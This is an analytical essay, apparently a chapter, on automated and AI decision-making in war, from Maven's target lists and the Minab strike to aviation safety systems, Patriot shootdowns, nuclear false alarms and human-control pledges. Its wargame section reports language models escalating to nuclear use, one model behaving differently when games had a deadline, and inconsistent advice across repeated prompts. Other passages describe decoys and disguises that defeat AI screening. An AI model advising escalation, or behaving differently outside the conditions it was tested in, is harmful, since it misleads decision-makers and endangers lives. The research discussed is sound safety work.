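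The Pentagon could settle some of this by releasing its report on the Iran school strike. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said in mid-October that the investigation was nearly complete, but advisers to the defence secretary intended to withhold the report until after the elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

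Listing the Minab site was the kind of mistake that a veto can in principle correct. But an agenda also includes the information attached to each entry, and the Minab entry lacked the 2019 observations. A reviewer who checked commercial satellite images outside the file could have recognised the school. The officials said no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Central Command's team of such specialists had shrunk from ten people to one.

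Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours, or just over a week's work for ten people. The United States chose the date of the attack, so the shortage of time to review the first day's targets was partly its own decision. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours of staff time to minutes. A commander can use the time saved to examine each target more closely or to strike more targets.

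### Arguments for machine-written agendas

Any list leaves something out, so the machine's list should be compared with what people would look at without the software. An officer who picked 50 of the 1,000 contacts at random would see, on average, one hostile contact every two days. With the machine's list, she sees eight a day. An experienced officer would do better than chance, but she'd still leave most of the contacts unread, and nobody would know why she chose the ones she read.

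A fixed ranking also applies the same criteria at four in the morning as at noon. Engineers can rerun it on last month's contacts with a different threshold and see exactly which entries would have changed, which they can't do with watch officers' judgments.

Software may also detect things that people overlook. After Minab, Palantir reportedly added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter said it had already found some anomalies, according to Zee News. The claim is anonymous and includes no numbers, but the idea is sensible because comparing thousands of files with recent imagery exhausts people.

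Whether this would have saved the school depends on what the software could read. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Combining records makes a note less likely to go unread in a separate system, but it also leaves fewer independent sources that could give the commander a rival proposal.

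### Arguments against them

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) makes the main case against letting AI write the list of targets. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes what he calls the triage trap from automation bias. With automation bias, the commander can at least see the other plausible targets, but in the triage trap they never appear. Training her to be more sceptical therefore addresses automation bias but not the triage trap, where she has nothing to compare the recommendation with.

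When software flags something by mistake, people can at least check it. According to CNN, a US intelligence report written partly with AI wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation against the ship when further investigation exposed the error. If the software had missed a ship that really carried such material, there would have been no operation and probably no investigation.

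A targeting system can also widen the range of people a military considers attacking. Israel's air force ran short of targets in Gaza in 2014 and 2021, and the military set up its targets division in 2019 to address such shortages. An official with experience of earlier operations told the Guardian that forces had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members, but now attacked suspected operatives' homes regardless of rank. Commanders wanted more strikes after the attacks of 7 October 2023, so the software can't be the only cause of the change. But a military that can find thousands of junior operatives has to decide whether to attack them, a decision it rarely faces when analysts find 50 targets a year.

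A review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that the Gospel had data on what counted as a target but not on what didn't, because analysts had discarded the intelligence they examined and rejected. A system trained only on accepted targets has little information about where the category ends, so it may keep proposing the kinds of building that people have already ruled out.

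Opponents adapt as well. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's surveillance cameras. A role-player left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered, and the system gave that camera's feed a low priority because he didn't match the patterns it had learned to detect. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised him by his gait. Talbert also cites publicly available accounts of Chinese exercises in which one side struck decoys instead of real threats and lost around half its force. One anecdote and some secondhand accounts aren't enough to establish how often such tricks succeed, but opponents clearly have a reason to try them.

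The limit of 50 makes the screening system especially easy to flood. If an enemy sends 25 cheap decoys that score higher than every other contact, they push the 25 lowest entries off the list, including one of the eight hostile contacts. Fifty decoys would push off all eight. If the system instead listed every contact above a fixed threshold, the 50 decoys would displace nothing, but the officer would have 100 entries to review in a shift meant for 50.

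People may also stop forming their own view of the situation. Talbert considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. People seem to have made this kind of assumption when they expected Maven to catch stale intelligence. Officers who have only ever worked from a ranked list may also struggle to say what a good list would contain, which the navy would need to know to judge the ranking.

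### Proposed remedies

Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even if this takes longer. In the agenda-setter model, adding a rival proposal at 45 brings the result from 29 points away from the commander's preference to five. However, a system required to produce an alternative can produce a poor one, such as a strike at 95 alongside the one at 79. The alternative should therefore come from people, or from software with a different objective and different data. In targeting, the most useful alternative is often an innocent explanation. Someone assigned to argue that the Minab compound was no longer a base would have had a reason to look for recent images.

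Stating uncertainty takes less effort, but a bare probability may do little good. If the underlying file is wrong, a 95% confidence based on it is wrong too. The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images of Minab, and a reviewer would have learned more from the images' age than from a score. Talbert would also hide the system's confidence until the analyst has recorded her own judgement, so that the number doesn't influence it. This protects her assessment of entries on the list but doesn't change which entries she sees.

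Of these remedies, only random audits measure what the ranking leaves out. Opponents cannot learn to evade them, because no disguise changes the chance of selection. Audits also supply training examples that the ranking did not choose, which helps with the feedback loop. An organisation could print the latest estimate of what the ranking misses at the top of each list, such as "about two hostile contacts a day do not appear here". However, audits divert scarce patrols to contacts that are almost always harmless, and in a war a commander will be tempted to cancel them first. For a system that proposes people or buildings to attack, an audit should also sample the entries that reviewers approved, because mistaken approvals kill bystanders.

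Criteria that people write in advance can block a bad entry before anyone reviews it. A rule requiring an image from the past year for every building on the list would have kept the Minab school off until someone obtained one, and that image would have shown the playground. Such rules are easy to inspect, and they apply equally to every target. But they don't control how a trained system ranks the targets that pass, and the people who write them can make them too permissive. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, commanders themselves set high limits on civilian deaths.

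Each of these measures takes time. Talbert accepts that defences against missiles or swarms may have to skip some of them, and would concentrate the delays in deliberate strikes. He would also make questioning a target as easy for officers as approving it, because officers short of time will mostly approve if approval takes one click and a challenge takes five.

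## Decisions with seconds or minutes to spare

An officer with an hour can question a target, but some decisions must be made in seconds or minutes. A human veto takes time, so the case for letting the machine decide should be strongest for these decisions. It is strong for aircraft that are about to hit something. Air defence and nuclear warning allow a little more time, but both machines and people have a worse record there.

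### Airliners on a collision course

Most airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates how soon each will come closest. Roughly 15 to 35 seconds before a possible collision, it issues an advisory to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The pilot usually flies the manoeuvre herself, so she can ignore the advisory.

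On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for them was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and a visual collision warning. He noticed the danger late. With 43 seconds left, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed its crew to climb, and the 757's instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his order, while the 757's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

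| | 757 follows TCAS and descends | 757 stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | They separate | They separate |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | They collide | They separate |

The controller's order would have worked if the 757 had stayed level. He didn't know what either TCAS unit had advised, because the units did not send their advisories to the ground. The German investigators found that the international rules on which instruction took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. Seventeen months before the collision, two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other after a similar conflict between controller and TCAS instructions.

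In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, made explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Much of the benefit comes from having one rule that both crews know. Following the machine also makes sense because the units on the two aircraft coordinate with each other and have fresher data than the controller, who has to speak to one aircraft at a time.

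### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's F-16 fighter has a system that takes the controls to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. The system, which entered service in 2014, continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and has almost no room left to recover, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and hands back control. The pilot can override it. Its designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions.

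In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His aircraft went into a steep dive at over 300 metres a second, and his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft up. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer credited it with saving about a dozen pilots. The evidence for such rescues is unusually good because engineers can calculate from the recorded flight path where the aircraft would have hit. A full assessment would also count the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

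### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

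The pilots repeatedly overrode MCAS, but it kept repeating the action. They could also cut power to the motor that moved the tail, as another crew had done on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the failed sensor set off several other alarms at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not reproduced those alarms when it tested how quickly pilots would respond. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand.

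Boeing's redesign compares readings from the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. It also lets MCAS act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, with no more force than the pilot can counter.

TCAS and the F-16's system each have a single narrow aim, so nobody has to guess what they prioritise. Engineers can test them thousands of times and get clear results, such as whether an aircraft clears a hill. Both intervene late, when a person has little time left to do better, and briefly, so a mistaken intervention usually does little harm. Their sensors are also reliable enough for the task. MCAS had a narrow aim and a testable outcome too, but it relied on one sensor and could intervene repeatedly. The outcomes of a system that decides whom to attack are seldom as easy to test.

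### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system has tens of seconds, sometimes a minute, to determine whether an object is an enemy. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies them by speed, height, flight path and response to a coded radio query. An operator has to approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, one after a crew decided to fire and the other without a crew decision.

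The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The British inquiry set out how several faults combined:

1. The Tornado did not answer the radio query, probably because its equipment had lost power.
2. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria covered missiles from around the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat.
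3. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew lacked the wider picture that headquarters could have provided.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and rely on the system.

The crew fired and killed both airmen. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

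The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). A false missile track appeared on the operators' screens, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, thinking she could still decide whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

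In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot operations had been largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement, better identification, and better communications. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, even a very small error rate could lead to the shootdown of a friendly aircraft. The system did well against the missiles, so turning it off would also have led to deaths. The Patriot's task was much harder than the F-16's because it had to identify objects as well as predict their paths.

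More operator involvement would have helped only if the operators had a way to check the computer's classification. The crew that shot down the Tornado did make the decision, but they relied on that classification and had no independent view of the aircraft.

### Missile warnings

A missile from the other side of the world takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. Detecting the missile, checking the warning and sending orders use up much of that time, which can leave a president only a few minutes to decide.

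On 9 November 1979, screens at the main US command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, and none had detected a missile. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

On 3 June 1980, missile warning screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, then about 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing and differed between command centres, while the sensors showed no missiles. Engineers traced the fault to a computer chip that cost less than a dollar. The warning network continually sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

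American officers could compare the alarm with sensors that the fault had not affected. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983, could not make such a check in time. A new satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more, but ground radars could not have detected real missiles until several minutes later. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

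Petrov could not launch anything himself. Nobody knows whether his superiors would have retaliated if he had passed on the warning as genuine, since other officers and the radars might have stopped the process. But he used information the computer did not have about what a real attack would probably look like.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which went on duty in 1985, dealt with the shortage of time differently. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing partly on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it. Leaders would activate the system in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the military leadership, launch authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered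 a fully automatic version but did not adopt it.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning instead of waiting. This is a serious argument for some automation, since the machine gives a person more time to decide instead of taking the decision away. But Perimeter also moves the hardest decision to the bunker officers, who would have almost no information except what the system gave them. An accident or a faulty sensor during a war could mislead them.

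### How much the near misses prove

These cases show that warning systems can fail badly and that people can catch the failure, which is why they are often cited as proof that a human should make the final decision. They are much weaker evidence of how reliably people catch such failures. If officers correctly reject three false alarms out of three, their true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level, because someone who fails 63% of the time has a 5% chance of three successes in a row (0.37³).

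The cases are also a biased sample. If an officer had mistaken a false alarm for an attack and started a nuclear war, few people would have survived to record it. Payne (2026) similarly argues in *AI Arms and Influence* that the custom of not using nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is because nobody has observed the crises that would have broken it. Cases in which an officer rightly doubted an alarm also make better stories than the thousands of routine alarms that officers dismiss without difficulty.

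Relying on people's doubt has limits too. In July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner within minutes of take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, reported that it was descending towards them. Someone who had checked the computer's data could have corrected their error.

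Independent evidence mattered in most of these cases. The Americans in 1979 had sensors to compare with their screens. The Patriot crew had a single classification and no picture from headquarters, and the first version of MCAS did not compare its own two sensors. A human veto is much more useful when the person has information that the machine's fault has not affected.

### The case for an American "dead hand"

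Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both worked in US Air Force education, made the best-known recent case for automated retaliation in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between detection and impact, while the American command system was ageing. The president might soon have too little time to detect an attack, decide and give the order, which could tempt an enemy to strike first. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct a response the president had chosen in advance.

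Like the targeting doctrine Santoro proposes, this would have people set the policy and the machine apply it. If deterrence worked, the system would never have to act.

Luke O'Brien replied with *Whither Skynet?* (2019). General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's AI centre and generally promoted military AI, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated. The main objection is that nobody can test such a system against real nuclear attacks, and a mistake would be irreversible. To use invented figures, if the yearly chance of a real attack were one in 10,000 and that of a false alarm good enough to pass every automatic check were one in 1,000, the system would on average start ten wars by mistake for every attack it answered. Whatever the real probabilities, a designer would have to make convincing false alarms rarer than nuclear attacks just for the system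 to be right more often than wrong.

The benefit is also smaller than it seems. American submarines at sea can survive a surprise attack and retaliate hours later, so the president does not have to fire within minutes. This argument is weaker if an attack also destroys the leadership and its communications, which was part of Lowther and McGiffin's concern. But sturdier communications and a clear line of succession would address that risk without letting a sensor reading trigger a launch. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss why the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command, although Russia may.

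A more modest proposal is to let AI advise the president. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast explains that supporters expect AI to find real threats in noisy data faster than people can, and to list possible responses. The speaker counters with Cold War false alarms, in which automated systems failed and people chose not to escalate. AI advice could still help, for instance by finding a contradiction between two sensors, but it would also influence which options the president considered when there was the least time to question the advice.

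Time pressure may also make it harder to distinguish between a system that advises and one that decides. Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton, says in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* that very short timelines could give military planners stronger reasons to rely on AI.

### Early games with language models

Researchers have begun to test what language models would recommend in such a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by having them run eight invented countries and choose actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in ways the team could not predict. Arms races developed, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

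Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack* concluded that AI systems are more likely than humans to choose the nuclear option. The experiment could not establish this because it had no human players. A separate study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. It found that the models could be more aggressive, but the game had no nuclear options. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

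### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran 21 games between newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each game had two invented nuclear powers, each led by a model. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

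At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the 95% figure for threats and signals. Payne's paper reports 95% both for actual tactical use and for games in which both sides signalled. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

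All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation and the game's random accidents raised it to the maximum. Some of the paper's footnotes wrongly describe these two cases as GPT-5.2's choices. The accidents represented technical failures and misunderstandings, and the opponent could not tell them from deliberate escalation.

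GPT-5.2 behaved differently when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won 75% of the games with deadlines. A developer who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it unusually restrained. But the deadline set when the game ended and did not reduce the time GPT-5.2 had to think. A losing player who knows the game is on its last turn has little to gain from caution and won't face the consequences of recklessness on a later turn. The finding is therefore more about how models respond to imminent defeat than how they cope with a shortage of time.

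The rules also favoured escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but concessions had no obvious benefit. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other scenario details.

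### Replies to Payne

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which two models led nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the models set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received more tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. This suggests that the objective matters more than any general tendency to escalate. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. They stress that they don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered.

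Panda and Reddie (2026) offer an alternative explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and their private doubts seldom appear in training data. A model could therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders think. Panda and Reddie also insist that games between models provide evidence about models and very little about human leaders. This is a good reason not to treat the 95% as a forecast of war, but the result is still relevant to anyone who plans to ask a model for advice.

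In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 scenarios in many versions, five times each, and received about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. The models chose nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

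The 2% and 95% figures differ partly because they measure different things. Jensen's 2% is for single decisions, while Payne's 95% is for whole games, which averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the models, the scenarios and the way a choice on one turn provokes the next.

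The benchmark's more worrying result for an adviser is inconsistency. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the most consistent model in these scenarios and the most likely to choose nuclear use.

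The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies rather than bias. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Jensen's team asked single multiple-choice questions and had no human answers for comparison, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model would be worse than a president's existing advisers.

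RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes another, less alarming set of simulations, in which models usually limited their nuclear attacks and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining. Taken together, these experiments give strong reason not to rely on a model's advice just because it behaved well in one kind of test. They can't show how often a real crisis would lead to nuclear use.

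### Pledges on human control

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements, which differ in scope.

| State | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2022 and 2026) | The decision, its execution and the actions that inform it |
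| Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on use (2022) | The same |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | The decision |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role in the nuclear field (2026) | Unspecified |
| India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons remain under human control (2026) | The decision |
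| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions on use, and endorsed the broader wording in 2024 | The decision, its execution and the actions that inform it |

Pakistan endorsed the broader wording at a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI. About 60 countries adopted the non-binding text. China did not sign it and the organisers had not invited Russia, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes that the official Chinese summary of their meeting made the same point.

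Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "super intelligence", which should not act autonomously in major military actions. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported his remarks. The agreement as he described it covers more than nuclear weapons but does not define "involved" or "major". A declaration by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin at the same summit promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

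At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons, specifically mentioning the use of AI in early-warning systems. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

These pledges have some value because a government that adopted a fully automatic launch system would be publicly breaking its word. But the states have not agreed on definitions or on limits to the use of AI in nuclear operations, and the Arms Control Association reports no active talks among the major powers on putting the principle into practice. The US Congress passed a law that protects human action only in carrying out the president's decisions, which is narrower than the administration's pledge.

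The largest gap in a pledge that humans will make the decision to launch is that it doesn't cover warnings produced by machines. A president who orders retaliation because software has mistaken sunlight for missiles is still making a human decision. Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, would also satisfy the pledge, because officers in the bunker would decide whether to launch. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information, but the leaders would still formally make the decision.

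The American, British and French wording could cover warning, since a warning informs the decision, but it does not specify whether a person must examine the original sensor data or only read the computer's conclusion. AI's present role in US nuclear operations appears limited. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority for the Pentagon than planning and intelligence, though work continues on uses such as protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack.

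Before AI's role in attack warning grows, governments could agree not to report an AI-generated warning to a leader as a confirmed attack until a second, independent kind of sensor has also detected the attack and a person has compared the two sets of data. US practice already seeks confirmation from both satellites and radar. The rule would use some of the few minutes available, and other countries could not easily verify compliance because satellites can't observe warning software the way they can missile silos.

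## Responsibility and the rules on human decision

Governments that pledge human control over nuclear weapons assume that a human decision has value beyond its accuracy. Some philosophers argue that a person must be answerable for every deliberate killing, and others that it matters to the victim whether a person or a machine decided. Lawmakers and armies have taken up both ideas, but most of their rules don't specify how much the person deciding has to understand or do.

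### The responsibility gap

People normally blame someone for a harm only if she had some control over its cause and could have foreseen the result. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody meets these conditions. The maker of an ordinary machine can describe in advance how it will behave, and a user who ignores the instructions takes responsibility for what follows. But if a machine keeps changing its behaviour as it learns, neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that societies must either give up such machines or accept that some of the harm the machines do will be nobody's fault.

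Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people, and the more autonomous it is, the less they determined what it did. The commander sent it out but did not order this attack. The aircraft chose the target, but punishing it would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow believes a just war requires someone to be accountable for the deaths, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He compares them to child soldiers, whom adults can't fully control but who are too young to be fully responsible.

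The argument is least convincing about the commander. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but this does not excuse him. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that she can't predict its targets is likewise responsible for taking the risk. How much blame she deserves depends on what she knew. If the manufacturer hid the weapon's error rate, it deserves much of the blame.

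Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), also argue that a death can be tolerable even if nobody is to blame for it. Engineers build bridges to withstand all but the most extreme storms, and if their standard was reasonable, nobody is necessarily at fault when a worse storm brings a bridge down. An army could set a similar standard for its weapons, as long as it shared the risks fairly. The comparison works only if somebody has measured how often the weapon fails. That can be harder than calculating how much wind a bridge will bear, because a navy may never learn how many of the boats it attacked were harmless.

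Opacity makes a genuine responsibility gap more likely, because the people involved may have taken every precaution they knew of. A developer who rewarded an agent for reaching the coin had chosen the right objective, and before researchers had described goal misgeneralisation, it would have been harsh to call her careless. A contractor who now trains a screening system on exercises in which every enemy is fast has less of an excuse. The gap shrinks as knowledge of typical failures spreads, at least where the law expects developers to act on that knowledge.

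### The nearest human

A rule that puts one person in charge formally settles who is responsible, but the wrong person may get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas the operator protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators who took the light to mean that the valve was shut received much of the blame.

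A later case is less one-sided. In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the emergency braking that came with the car. The driver had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was plainly at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching for rare failures, and had removed a safeguard that did not depend on her attention.

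A few chosen cases are enough to show that naming a responsible person is a poor test of accountability, though they can't establish how often operators take the blame for other people's decisions. If Lavender's reviewers really had 20 seconds for each name, holding them responsible for every strike would meet Sparrow's demand but let off the commanders who set that pace.

### Whether it matters who decides

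Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the dignity objection at the Human Rights Council in 2013, when he called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots. On this view, a machine that selects a person to die treats him as a set of data. It can't understand what it is taking from him or decide to show mercy. That would be wrong even if the machine never misidentified anyone, so no test of its accuracy could answer the objection.

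Critics reply that war already kills people whom nobody has considered as individuals. A gunner who shells a map reference doesn't know who is there. Defenders of the objection can answer that a person at least chose to fire at that place and time, and that most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, which go off without that choice. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a small area for an hour also chooses a place and a time. The objection is therefore strongest against weapons that search for people over wide areas and long periods, and it hardly applies to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

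Suppose a villager has a 3% chance of being killed by mistake if soldiers search her village and a 1% chance if machines do. She might sensibly prefer the machines, and anyone who would forbid them on grounds of dignity has to explain why she should bear the extra risk. A defender of the ban could say that the wrong lies in how a state treats people, so one villager's preference can't cancel it. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, warned in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) against relying on dignity alone, because people mean many different things by it.

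### Arkin's case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait until the target is confirmed, and it does not shoot out of fear or revenge. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

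Arkin proposed an ethical governor, a component that sits between a robot's decision to attack and its weapon. The governor permits an attack only if no rule forbids it and at least one rule, such as a mission order, requires it. People write these rules from the laws of war and the mission's orders, so people can also read them. The governor in effect lets one machine veto another, and like Carey's shutdown module, it is small enough for engineers to check separately.

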